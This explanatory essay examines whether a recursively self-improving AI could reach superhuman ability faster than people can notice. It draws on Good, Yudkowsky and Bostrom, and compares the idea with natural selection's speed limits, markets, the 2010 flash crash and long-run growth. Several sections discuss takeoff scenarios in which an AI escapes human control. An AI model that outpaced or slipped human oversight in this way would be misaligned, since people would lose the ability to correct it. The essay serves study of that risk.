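# Why a self-improving AI might arrive without warning, and how recursive optimisation differs from evolution and markets

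## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do some or all of the work of making better AI systems, which then take over that work. Since the middle of the twentieth century, several researchers have argued that this process could carry AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, perhaps too quickly for people to notice and respond in time. They reason that a better AI does better AI research, so each gain helps produce the next. Natural selection and markets also produce good designs, but those designs mostly leave the process that made them unchanged. For example, a better wing helps a bird fly but does not make natural selection better at designing wings.

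### Where the argument comes from

The best-known statement of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition, but Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it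 more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Good described machines designing better machines in a 1959 report, before the famous paragraph. He already used the word "explosion" there, and added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), goes back further, to Turing's remark in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

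In his paragraph, Good gave a reason why one machine could build a better one, but did not say how long each round would take, how much better each machine would be than the last, or what onlookers would see while it happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, addressed the question of speed in a 2008 blog post, first called "Optimization and the Singularity" and later retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He asked what had set the speed of earlier processes that produced good designs, and whether the same thing would hold back an AI. The post became a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which records an online debate of late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's conclusion.

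### Optimisation processes and their two levels

Yudkowsky used the term "optimisation process" to cover natural selection, markets, engineers and AIs. It means anything that reliably finds designs or outcomes that a random pick would almost never hit. For example, if a car's parts were jumbled at random, the result would almost certainly not travel at all, let alone as well as the car did. Whatever put the parts in their proper order found one of the tiny fraction of possible arrangements that work.

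In another 2008 post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this. He ranks all *N* possible outcomes by the standard of the process in question, then counts the number *n* that are at least as good as the one the process reached. The score is log₂(*N*/*n*), in bits.

Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches, which makes 1,024 possible settings, and it runs better on some settings than on others. A technician finds a setting that only three others equal or beat. A random pick would do at least as well 4 times in 1,024, or one time in 256, so the technician's search scores log₂ 256, or 8 bits. Finding the single best setting would have scored 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits, and a working car scores far more.

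The score depends on how outcomes are ranked and on what counts as a random pick, and Yudkowsky granted that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems. It also measures how hard an outcome is to reach rather than how valuable it is. A later post, *How to measure optimisation power*, gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only a tiny bit better, which would be no cause for alarm. The score also leaves out time, so an engineer working for an afternoon and natural selection working for a million years might both reach a 30-bit result. A score for the finished design therefore cannot settle the dispute about self-improving AI, which is mostly about how fast a process gets results and whether that rate changes.

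None of this requires a mind or a purpose. In natural selection, the ranking is how successfully a replicator gets copied. Yudkowsky called the description an approximation even for people, because neither evolution nor humans have fully consistent preferences.

Yudkowsky then distinguished the object level, which is whatever the process is improving, from the meta level, which is the method that does the improving. In the living world before humans, a cat is at the object level, and mutation, recombination and reproduction are at the meta level. The cat is far more complicated than the method that produced it. A better cat normally has no effect on how that method works, so he called the meta level "protected".

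A process with a protected method can still speed up. One adaptation opens the way to others, and one scientific discovery makes the next possible, so designs can accumulate faster and faster although the method stays the same. Yudkowsky compares this to someone leaping between islands, where good islands tend to lie next to better ones but the jumper's legs never get stronger. In a *recursive* process, the results improve the process itself, as if the leaps also strengthened the jumper's legs, so its speed depends on what it has already achieved. Both kinds of process can produce an accelerating curve, so the curve alone is not enough to tell them apart.

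### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and takeoff

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in both strict and broad senses. Yudkowsky's 2008 post is about the strict case, an AI that understands its own source code and design and rewrites both. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term much more broadly. He includes both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new successor, whether humans still do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains soon fizzle out or explode. The broad sense suits the way companies now build AI, with one model helping to produce the next. But in that sense, "recursive self-improvement has begun" tells readers very little unless they also know how much of the work humans still do.

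An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes it from a general economic speed-up, such as the one in Hanson's model, where computers run emulations of scanned human brains and more computers therefore mean more skilled workers. Hanson concluded that the world economy might then double every few months, but nothing in his model is smarter than an existing human or designs a smarter successor. Ord makes a similar distinction among recent models. Some that are described as models of an intelligence explosion assume an AI as good at research as a human and then track how cheaply it runs. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more exact name, because it is the amount of labour that explodes. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also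 work on improving its intelligence.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted takeoffs by how long they last:

| Takeoff | Length | Room for response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Time to adapt while it happens |
| Moderate | Months or years | Some, but far less than in a slow takeoff |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost none; the outcome rests on earlier preparations |

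Bostrom wrote that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and did not rule out a slow one, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. He measured a takeoff's length from the point when AI reaches roughly human level, so a takeoff that lasts a week would count as fast even if decades of visible progress came before it.

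Bostrom also gave a formula for the speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how little a system improves for a given amount of effort. "Optimisation power" here means the effort put into improving the system, whereas Yudkowsky uses the same term for a measure, in bits, of the result. The formula is true by definition, so it proves nothing by itself, but it identifies which quantities to estimate. Progress speeds up if effort grows faster than recalcitrance. Bostrom expected effort to grow in two stages. First, people would put in more money and attention once AI reached human level. Later, the system would pass what he called the crossover, the point beyond which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than the work of others. After that, each gain in its ability would also increase the effort going into improving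 it.

### The argument in five premises

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each supplied parts of the argument. Assembled, it looks like this:

1. Evolution and markets improve things by a method that they hardly change.
2. An AI could improve its own method.
3. Such feedback can sustain itself.
4. Nothing slows it to human pace.
5. People would not recognise it in time.

The conclusion is that an AI could gain capability faster than people can notice and respond.

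The premise about evolution and markets includes the word "hardly" because Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. Sexual recombination, cells and DNA changed how natural selection works, and he held that each was rare and important enough to open a new epoch in the history of life. When he wrote about humans, he discussed science and technology more than markets. He argued that people have invented writing and the experimental method but still think with the same brain structures as the first farmers. Extending the claim to markets means holding that competition constantly changes products but barely changes the human judgement behind them.

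This premise is meant to counter the argument that, if we extrapolate from the long record of biological and economic growth, AI will add only another modest bend to the curve. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of optimised product against time is the wrong one to use. He wanted to plot the product against the optimisation power put in. On his graph, an AI might look much like everything before it, with a given effort producing the usual gain. But the gains would return as further effort, so the curve over time would look quite different.

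The argument holds that an AI could improve its own method only above some threshold of ability. A weak AI would achieve nothing by trying, and Yudkowsky compared it to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. The argument doesn't require everything to be open to change. The laws of physics would stay fixed, and at first so would the machine code, but neither does any of the designing. In a human researcher, the brain stays fixed, and it does nearly all of the designing.

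Good asserted, with the word "unquestionably" and no argument, that the feedback sustains itself. In 2013 Yudkowsky called this the open problem, asking whether an AI can get sustained returns from reinvesting better thinking in the improvement of its thinking. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who saw the key issue as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. More generally, the question is how large the feedback multiplier is, meaning the amount of improvement that one unit of improvement causes in the next round. The process keeps itself going if the multiplier is above one, but if it is below one, each round adds less than the last and the gains die away.

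A multiplier above one does not determine how fast the process runs. If each round took twenty years, a self-sustaining process could run for a century, leaving people ample time to debate it. The claim that nothing slows the process to human pace is therefore a separate one, and it has two parts. First, the generation time, Ord's term for the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, must be short or become short. Second, the loop must not be held back by a bottleneck, which is an input, such as computing power or the time needed to run experiments, that stays scarce however clever the researcher is.

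The last premise concerns how much warning people get. Warning time runs from the first sign that those able to act can recognise to the last moment when action would still help. Having the relevant measurements isn't enough, since a company might read them as ordinary progress. According to Ord, a fast loop could shorten the warning time by making each new model a much bigger jump than the last. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems before it faces very powerful ones.

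The first four premises support the claim that self-improvement would be fast, but not equally. The first, about evolution and markets, supports it indirectly, by explaining why the past might be a poor guide. If that premise were false, an AI could still improve itself quickly, but the historical comparison would no longer give a reason to expect anything new. The second and third, that an AI could improve its own method and that the feedback can sustain itself, establish only that improvements lead to further improvements. The fourth, about human pace, is needed to conclude that this would happen quickly.

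The claim that a self-improving AI might arrive without warning depends on the fifth premise. A faster takeoff leaves less time to notice it, but speed is neither sufficient nor necessary for a lack of warning. People might correctly read clear signs for years before a takeoff that lasts only a few days. If a takeoff instead lasted several years inside a few companies, outsiders might not see the results, or might misread them, until it was too late to act.

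## How natural selection improves designs, and how fast it can go

Part of the argument's first premise is that evolution improves living things by a method it hardly changes. To test this, we need to know how fast the method can work and how often it has changed.

### A search without foresight

Natural selection requires that offspring differ from one another (variation), that they tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and that some leave more offspring than others because of those differences (differential reproduction). A variant that helps its carriers reproduce then becomes more common, and later variants arise in a population that already has it. Over many generations, this works as a search for better designs.

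This search has no foresight. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and a variant spreads because of what it does for its carriers now, not what it might make possible later. Chance sometimes spreads a useless or slightly harmful variant through a small population, but this drift is not directed towards better designs. A complex organ therefore normally has to evolve through steps that are each useful, whereas an engineer can spend years building a machine that doesn't work until it is finished.

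Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, considers how a new trait might evolve, such as an organ that lets fish detect electric fields. The organ would give a fish 20% more offspring, but 40 yes-or-no details have to be right. The chance of getting all 40 right by luck is about one in a trillion, so in practice no fish would. Worden therefore splits the organ into ten stages of four details, each of which gives 2% more offspring. About one fish in 16 has the first four details by luck. With a 2% advantage, these fish need about 130 generations to become half of the population, and only then can the second stage make much progress. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, not counting the wait for the right variants to appear. The example depends on every stage adding its own 2%. If the first four details did nothing until the other 36 were in place, the organ would almost certainly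 not evolve this way.

### One bit per generation

The simplest speed limit comes from counting how many animals fail to reproduce. In a population of constant size where each pair has four offspring, two of the four go on to reproduce on average, so half of each generation fails. If one animal in 1,024 carries a useful variant, the variant spreads fastest when every failure falls on an animal without it. The carriers' share of the population then doubles each generation, to one in 512, then one in 256, until every animal is a carrier after ten generations. Going from one in 1,024 to the whole population is a gain of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, which is one bit per generation.

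Species with more offspring have a higher limit. If each pair has 16 young and two survive to breed, the carriers' share can grow eightfold in a generation, which is 3 bits. With *N* offspring per pair, the limit is log₂(*N*/2) bits.

This limit applies to the gene pool as a whole, so all the useful variants in a species must share it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of one variant that adds 50% to its carriers' offspring and another that adds 1%. Animals with only the first will often outbreed animals with only the second, which slows the spread of the second. Real populations also fall short of the limit because many animals die by accident, whatever their genes. In the electric-sense example, the fish gain 40 bits in 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation.

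The geneticist Motoo Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation in 1961, taking a generation as the time a population needs to double. Worden derived the log₂(*N*/2) formula in 1995 and argued that it also held for species that reproduce sexually. He counted the information that shows up in the bodies and behaviour of a whole species. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while every member of another has blue, the second species has one bit more. He allowed for brief exceptions, such as a descendant of moles that might regain eyes within a few generations if the genes for building them had survived unused. He conceded that his mathematics was not rigorous.

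The doubling argument is about a single variant, whereas much of the later disagreement is about what happens when selection acts on thousands at once.

### Haldane's cost of selection

J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical population genetics, had reached a similar limit in 1957 by counting deaths. For a better gene variant to replace an older one, animals with the older one have to die or fail to breed more often than the rest. Stronger selection causes more of these deaths per generation but finishes in fewer generations. The two effects roughly cancel, so the total number of deaths hardly depends on how strong selection is.

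In the simplest case, each organism has one copy of the gene, and the new variant starts in a fraction *p* of the population. The total number of deaths is then ln(1/*p*) times the number of organisms in a generation. For a variant that starts in one organism in 10,000, that is about nine times the population. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, and a rare variant spreads very slowly if the other copy masks its effect. Haldane put the typical total at about 30 times the population.

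As a review essay in Inference explains, a species' reproductive capacity limits how many selective deaths it can sustain in each generation. If one gene substitution requires selective deaths equal to 30 times the population, and selection can remove a tenth of each generation, the substitution takes 300 generations, which was Haldane's estimate. If the human line separated from the chimpanzee line 7 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 280,000 generations, enough for only about 930 substitutions. The encyclopedia article *Haldane's dilemma* gives a similar figure, about 300,000 generations for a difference of 1,000 genes.

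Human and chimpanzee DNA differ in tens of millions of places, and a 1993 creationist book used Haldane's number to argue that humans and apes had not had enough time to diverge. But Kimura had already proposed in 1968 that most genetic change between species is neutral, meaning that it spreads by chance and requires no extra deaths. Biologists still disagree about how much is neutral, but the 930 substitutions need to account only for the changes that selection drove.

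Other geneticists rejected some of Haldane's assumptions. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121*, a reply to the 1993 book, points out that he broke his own assumption of a constant population size, and that he assumed two substitutions take twice as long as one. The second assumption matters more here. When an animal that lacks several useful variants dies, that one death helps all of them spread.

Frozen Evolution's *IV.2.1 Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* describes another restriction on the dilemma. Under hard selection, an animal with poor genes dies however its rivals are doing, so each substitution adds deaths. Under soft selection, animals compete for a limited number of places and the surplus would die anyway, so genes affect only which animals get the places.

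These corrections raise the limit but don't remove it. In 1977 Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that Haldane had overestimated the cost of selection. He still thought it was high enough that complex organisms in changing environments never finish adapting, and that most species are only a little better than their competitors.

### What sexual recombination adds

The physicist David MacKay challenged the one-bit limit in 1999 with a model in which each death affects the whole genome at once. In the model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

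If the positions start at random, the average animal has *G*/2 good ones, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Removing the half of the population with the fewest good positions raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√*G*. With a genome of 100 million positions, the standard deviation is 5,000, so one round of selection raises the average by about 4,000 good positions.

Without sexual reproduction, the young are near-copies of the survivors. After a few more rounds of selection, only copies of the best genome remain, and further progress has to wait for new mutations. MacKay put the gain in this case at about one bit per generation. Sexual recombination mixes the parents' genes, so the young differ from one another about as much as before, and the next round can gain about as much again. This raises the limit to the order of √*G* bits per generation, or about 10,000 for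 a genome of 100 million bits.

Worden calls the additive fitness in this model absurd. A protein doesn't work better and better as more of its DNA letters become correct, a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and an eye needs its parts to fit together. On his account, fitness is more like a product, in which a single zero wipes out everything else. He also points out that MacKay counted good positions in the genome, while he himself counted information in bodies and behaviour. (Biologists have no agreed way of counting: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* reports no consensus on the status of several uses of the idea.)

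The objection about products applies only if one bad variant can ruin the whole design. MacKay's result still holds if each bad variant lowers fitness by some percentage, because his model uses only the ranking of animals, and multiplying positive numbers gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. Real traits include both kinds. Thousands of variants with small effects influence human height, which is close to MacKay's case, while a new organ whose parts must all fit together is closer to Worden's.

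Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit that helps to explain the disagreement. They measure information by comparing the likely results of evolution with selection and without it. If selection would put the same DNA letter at a certain site every time, that site holds 2 bits, because there are four possible letters. If selection only makes one letter somewhat more likely, the site holds a fraction of a bit. Their limit is

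information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, not the number of offspring as before. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally members of the population reproduce. If half of them leave no offspring and the other half leave twice the average, *C* is one bit. Kimura's and Worden's limit is therefore roughly *C*, and the new limit is about *N* times as high.

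A population gets near this higher limit only if selection on each gene is weak. If selection is as strong as possible, only the single carrier of a new variant may breed. The variant then takes over in one generation, which gains log₂ *N* bits, but the amount of selection required is also log₂ *N*. Most of that selection only makes the variant spread faster and adds nothing to the final result. Weak selection improves the variant's odds only slightly and leaves its spread mostly to chance. Each gene then gains very little, but the amount of selection required falls much further than the gain, and the small gains add up across thousands of genes.

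Hledík and colleagues give the example of a population of 10,000 with *k* = 2 and a cost of only 0.03, for which the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would add up to 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. They think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. So populations are not generally limited to one bit per generation, although real ones may still gain information far more slowly than the new limit allows.

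These limits are all per generation, so the pace in years depends on how quickly an organism reproduces. A microbe that divides once a day goes through more than 9,000 generations in one 25-year human generation.

### How much information selection can maintain

Mutations also damage genes that already work, so some of the available selection is used up removing the damage. In mammals, copying errors affect roughly one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. By a traditional rule, it takes about one death to remove each harmful mutation, however mild. A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while one that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 animals before one of them dies of it. A genome with more letters to keep correct therefore needs more deaths to maintain it, and early work put the maximum at about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site.

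Yudkowsky's 2007 post used this rule to calculate a limit for mammals. He reasoned that with one bit of selection per generation and an error rate of 10⁻⁸, selection could maintain about 100 million letters of DNA, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits each. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so he concluded that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk really is junk.

His own simulation did not support the result. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with 1/μ² rather than 1/μ. A later summary on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, explains the error. Even if each mutation causes one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the animals that die tend to carry more of them than average.

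The arithmetic resembles MacKay's. If all 3 billion letters of the human genome mattered, each child would have about 30 new errors. If the average animal carries *n* errors, the standard deviation is about √*n*, and removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by roughly that amount. New errors and removals balance when √*n* is about 30, so the average animal carries about 900 errors, a tiny fraction of the genome. In general, a genome of *L* letters with a mutation rate of μ per letter per generation settles at about (μ*L*)² errors, which is less than *L* as long as *L* is less than 1/μ². For mammals that limit is 10¹⁶ letters, millions of times the size of the human genome. The calculation assumes random mating and perfect removal of the worse half, which no real species achieves.

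Yudkowsky added a notice asking readers not to cite his calculation. He still held the broader view, credited to the biologist George Williams, that evolution reached its limit long ago and has since mostly replaced old complexity with new. According to the LessWrong summary, the genome could still contain 25 megabytes of meaningful information or less, but the failed calculation does not establish that limit.

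In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection, that even if selection chose only a few bits, those could interact with many random bits until nearly all of them had a function. Yudkowsky answered that every letter with a function still needs protection from copying errors, however it acquired it.

Hledík and colleagues show when a limit like Yudkowsky's would hold. Under strong selection, a population can maintain about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, which is about 70 million bits for mammals. Yudkowsky's limit of 25 megabytes, or 200 million bits, is only about three times that. Under weak selection, the figure rises to about *N*/μ. For a population of 10,000, that would be a trillion bits, but the human genome could hold only 6 billion, so its size would be the limit.

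In one simulation, 40 organisms each had 1,000 freely recombining genes, and each good variant gave a 1% advantage. Each gene held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits at a very low cost of selection. Without recombination, the maximum is on the order of ln(*N*)/μ bits, however high the cost. No one has yet found a general limit on how much information selection can maintain at a given cost.

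### How far evolution has changed its own method

These formulas show roughly how much a change in evolution's method would help. If better copying cuts the error rate to a tenth, strong selection can maintain about ten times as much information. Recombination could speed up the gain of information by a factor of thousands if MacKay's assumptions hold, but by much less if Worden is right.

The genetic code, which translates DNA into proteins, is one of the oldest of these changes. Nearly all known organisms share it, with small variations, so it must be older than their last common ancestor, which probably lived more than 3 billion years ago. Yudkowsky dates the start of natural selection to 3.85 billion years ago, so the code arose fairly early and has changed little since.

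Regular sexual reproduction came much later. The oldest widely accepted fossils of a sexual organism, a red alga, are a little over a billion years old, but sex may have begun several hundred million years earlier. Evolution thus ran for roughly two to three billion years without sex, although bacteria can exchange genes in other ways. Two examples, the genetic code and sex, are too few to show whether such changes come faster over time.

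Evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful inherited variation, did not arise at a single time. Mutation and recombination rates differ by orders of magnitude between species. When a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep the old function while the other mutates towards a new one. *Chapter 23 Notes*, from a CSHL Press textbook, includes the heading "All Aspects of Genetic Systems Evolve". Yudkowsky's description of evolution's method as "protected" is therefore too strong if we take it literally.

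But evolution has no foresight about its own method, just as it has none about wings or eyes. A gene that raises the mutation rate can spread by staying attached to a useful mutation it helped to cause, but recombination soon separates the two. The prospect of the species adapting faster a million years later doesn't help the gene spread. Recombination also brings together variants that are good on their own, but breaks up combinations that are good only together. Better methods can therefore arise and be lost, and a lineage has no reliable way to build each one on the last. This supports the premise that evolution hardly changes its method.

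Krakauer (2011) argues in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* that the physics of error repair limits how fast information can pass from the environment into genes, and that evolved learning can overcome this limit. An animal can learn in a day where to find water, but in most species that knowledge largely dies with the animal. Knowledge began to accumulate on a large scale only when people could pass on skills through language and, later, writing.

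## How markets and research improve things, and what sets their pace

People's accumulated knowledge is scattered among many individuals, and markets are one way to use it. The argument's first premise covers markets as well as evolution.

### How a market finds better arrangements

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can make good use of facts that no single person knows. He granted that a committee of experts might collect most scientific knowledge. But he thought that much of the knowledge that matters is local and short-lived, such as a shipper knowing that a steamer is about to sail half empty, or a manager knowing that a machine is idle. Statistics cannot pass this knowledge on to a central planner, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in place and quality.

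Prices pass on enough information for people to act. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone. Its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it or switch to a substitute, without needing to know the cause. The switch raises the price of the substitute, so its users economise too, and the adjustment spreads to people who may never have thought about tin. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials. He didn't claim that the adjustments were perfect, and he noted that the system works less well when prices are rigid.

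Profit and loss then move resources between firms. Hayek observed that firms with the same equipment can have very different costs. Suppose flour sells for £100 a tonne, and one mill produces it for £90 while another spends £105. If each extra tonne of yearly capacity costs £100 to build, the first mill can expand by 10% a year out of its profits, which doubles its size in about seven years. The second has to copy its rival's methods, find savings of its own or close. Well-run mills come to produce more and more of the flour without anyone planning it.

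A market is an optimisation process that ranks arrangements by how much more customers will pay than the firm itself has to pay. A mill can therefore rank higher by dumping its waste in a river for free, even if this harms people downstream.

Markets have two advantages over natural selection. Investors can pay for years of work on a product that earns nothing until it is finished, and firms can copy a rival's good idea directly, whereas natural selection spreads a useful trait through descendants. People also change how markets work, as they did when they invented patents and the limited company. Such changes are rare compared with changes in products, and whether they make an economy recursive is a separate question.

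### Why prices move faster than factories

A price can change in a fraction of a second, but people take longer to respond. If tin becomes more expensive, a manufacturer may cut waste within days, while opening a new mine takes years. Hayek argued that economic decisions matter every day, not only when someone builds a factory, because managers must keep adjusting just to stop costs from rising. These quick adjustments make better use of existing equipment and skills. Larger improvements usually take longer because people have to build things and learn to use them.

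Markets also have to wait for old equipment to wear out. Suppose an old lorry costs £50 a trip to run, and a new model costs £30, plus £25 a trip to cover its purchase price. The owner has already paid for the old lorry, so replacing it would raise the cost of each trip from £50 to £55. It makes sense to keep the old lorry until it fails, even though the new one is cheaper to run. If lorries last 20 years and owners replace only those that wear out, about a twentieth of the fleet changes each year, and the new model takes ten years to reach half of it. Owners would scrap working lorries sooner only if the new model's full cost fell below £50 a trip.

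Markets include processes that run at very different speeds. Financial trading is among the fastest, and it already moves too quickly for the people in charge of it to keep up.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints most of its summary.

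The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and was then worth about $50,000. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, done partly by hand, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

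| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts to sell. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The high-frequency traders have built up about 3,300 contracts and now sell about 2,000. Trading volume rises, so the program sells faster. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but end up holding only about 200 more. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
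| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But much of the trading came from computers passing the same contracts back and forth, which added volume but no lasting buyers. When the volume doubled, so did the program's target. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the short-term traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

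The fall then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after large price moves, and their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. As buyers withdrew, some sell orders met only placeholder offers at absurd prices, and a few well-known shares changed hands for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

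People could see prices falling but could not find out why in time to do much about it. The regulators took 12 days to publish preliminary findings and almost five months to publish the full report. In 2015 the American authorities alleged that deceptive orders placed by a London trader had also contributed to the fall.

No part of this was recursive. Selling led to more selling, but none of the programs became better at trading. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to the same trading pattern as on the three days before, even while prices were collapsing. Fast machines that react to one another can therefore produce changes too quick for people to follow, even if the machines don't improve. The same could happen in AI, so a very fast change there would not by itself be evidence of recursive self-improvement.

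The exchange's safeguard stopped the fall because someone had installed it beforehand, which fits Bostrom's view that the outcome of a fast takeoff would depend on earlier preparations. But the crash is weak evidence about how fast anything can improve, because it moved prices for half an hour and didn't change the country's factories or skills.

### The long record of growth

An economy's capacity to produce changes much more slowly than its prices do. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted curves to estimates of world production over two million years and found three eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Production doubled about every 230,000 years while people lived by foraging and about every 900 years once most of them farmed. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) gave a doubling time of 15 years for the industrial era, though the figure depends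 on which curve one fits.

Production grew roughly a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before, and rose by a factor of a few hundred before the next era began. That is about eight doublings, which took foragers nearly two million years and farmers about 7,000. At 15 years each, eight doublings take only 120 years. In 1998 Hanson suggested that a still faster era might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the 2000 paper he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

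The word "weakly" matters because the record contains only two changes of era and the evidence for early production is very poor. A contributor to an online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that elaborate mathematics adds much to verbal debate when the data are so bad. He also pointed out that if a model is just a curve plus an unspecified error, every curve fits, because the error can account for any gap between the curve and the data.

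Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration by a feedback loop. His model predicts that for most of history the growth rate of the population was proportional to its size, and he found that the data supported this. As Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, explains, the model combines two ideas:

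- More people have more ideas. A better plough helps every farmer who copies it, so an idea is worth more in a large population, while the chance that someone will think of it is also higher.
- Better technology allows more people to live. Before modern times, extra food mostly led to more surviving children rather than to lasting gains in income, so the population grew until people were about as poor as before.

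Suppose 100 million people have enough ideas to raise the population the land can support by 0.1% a year. At that rate the population takes about 700 years to double. The 200 million then have twice as many ideas, even if they are no cleverer than their ancestors, so growth rises to 0.2% a year and the next doubling takes about 350 years.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Larger regions could support more people, so on his theory they should have advanced faster. When Europeans began to cross the oceans around 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This supports the theory, but there are only four cases, and the regions also differed in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

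The fit over time is also loose. By common estimates, the world's population more than tripled in the thousand years before 1 CE, from about 50 million to 170 million, but grew by only about half in the next thousand. Institutions probably mattered too, since people have less reason to invent if others can seize the proceeds.

The loop broke in the twentieth century, when better technology no longer led to a faster-growing population. As countries grew richer and more children survived, parents chose to have fewer of them. Schooling made each child more expensive, and as women's pay rose, they gave up more income when they took time away from work to raise children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. Most of the gains from new ideas now go into higher incomes.

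Even without this change, the loop could not have kept accelerating. A newborn takes about two decades to become an adult who might invent something, and people can raise only so many children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* argues that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. It adds that this biological limit might not apply if machine intelligence could substitute for human labour, because the supply of workers would no longer depend on births.

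### Why ideas get harder to find

Technology continued to improve after the loop broke, partly because a growing share of people went into research. But each researcher seems to achieve less than before. Ord describes a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones that includes two reasons for this. The first is duplication. If two laboratories race to make the same discovery, twice as many people are at work but the world learns little more. The second is that people tend to find the easy ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder to find.

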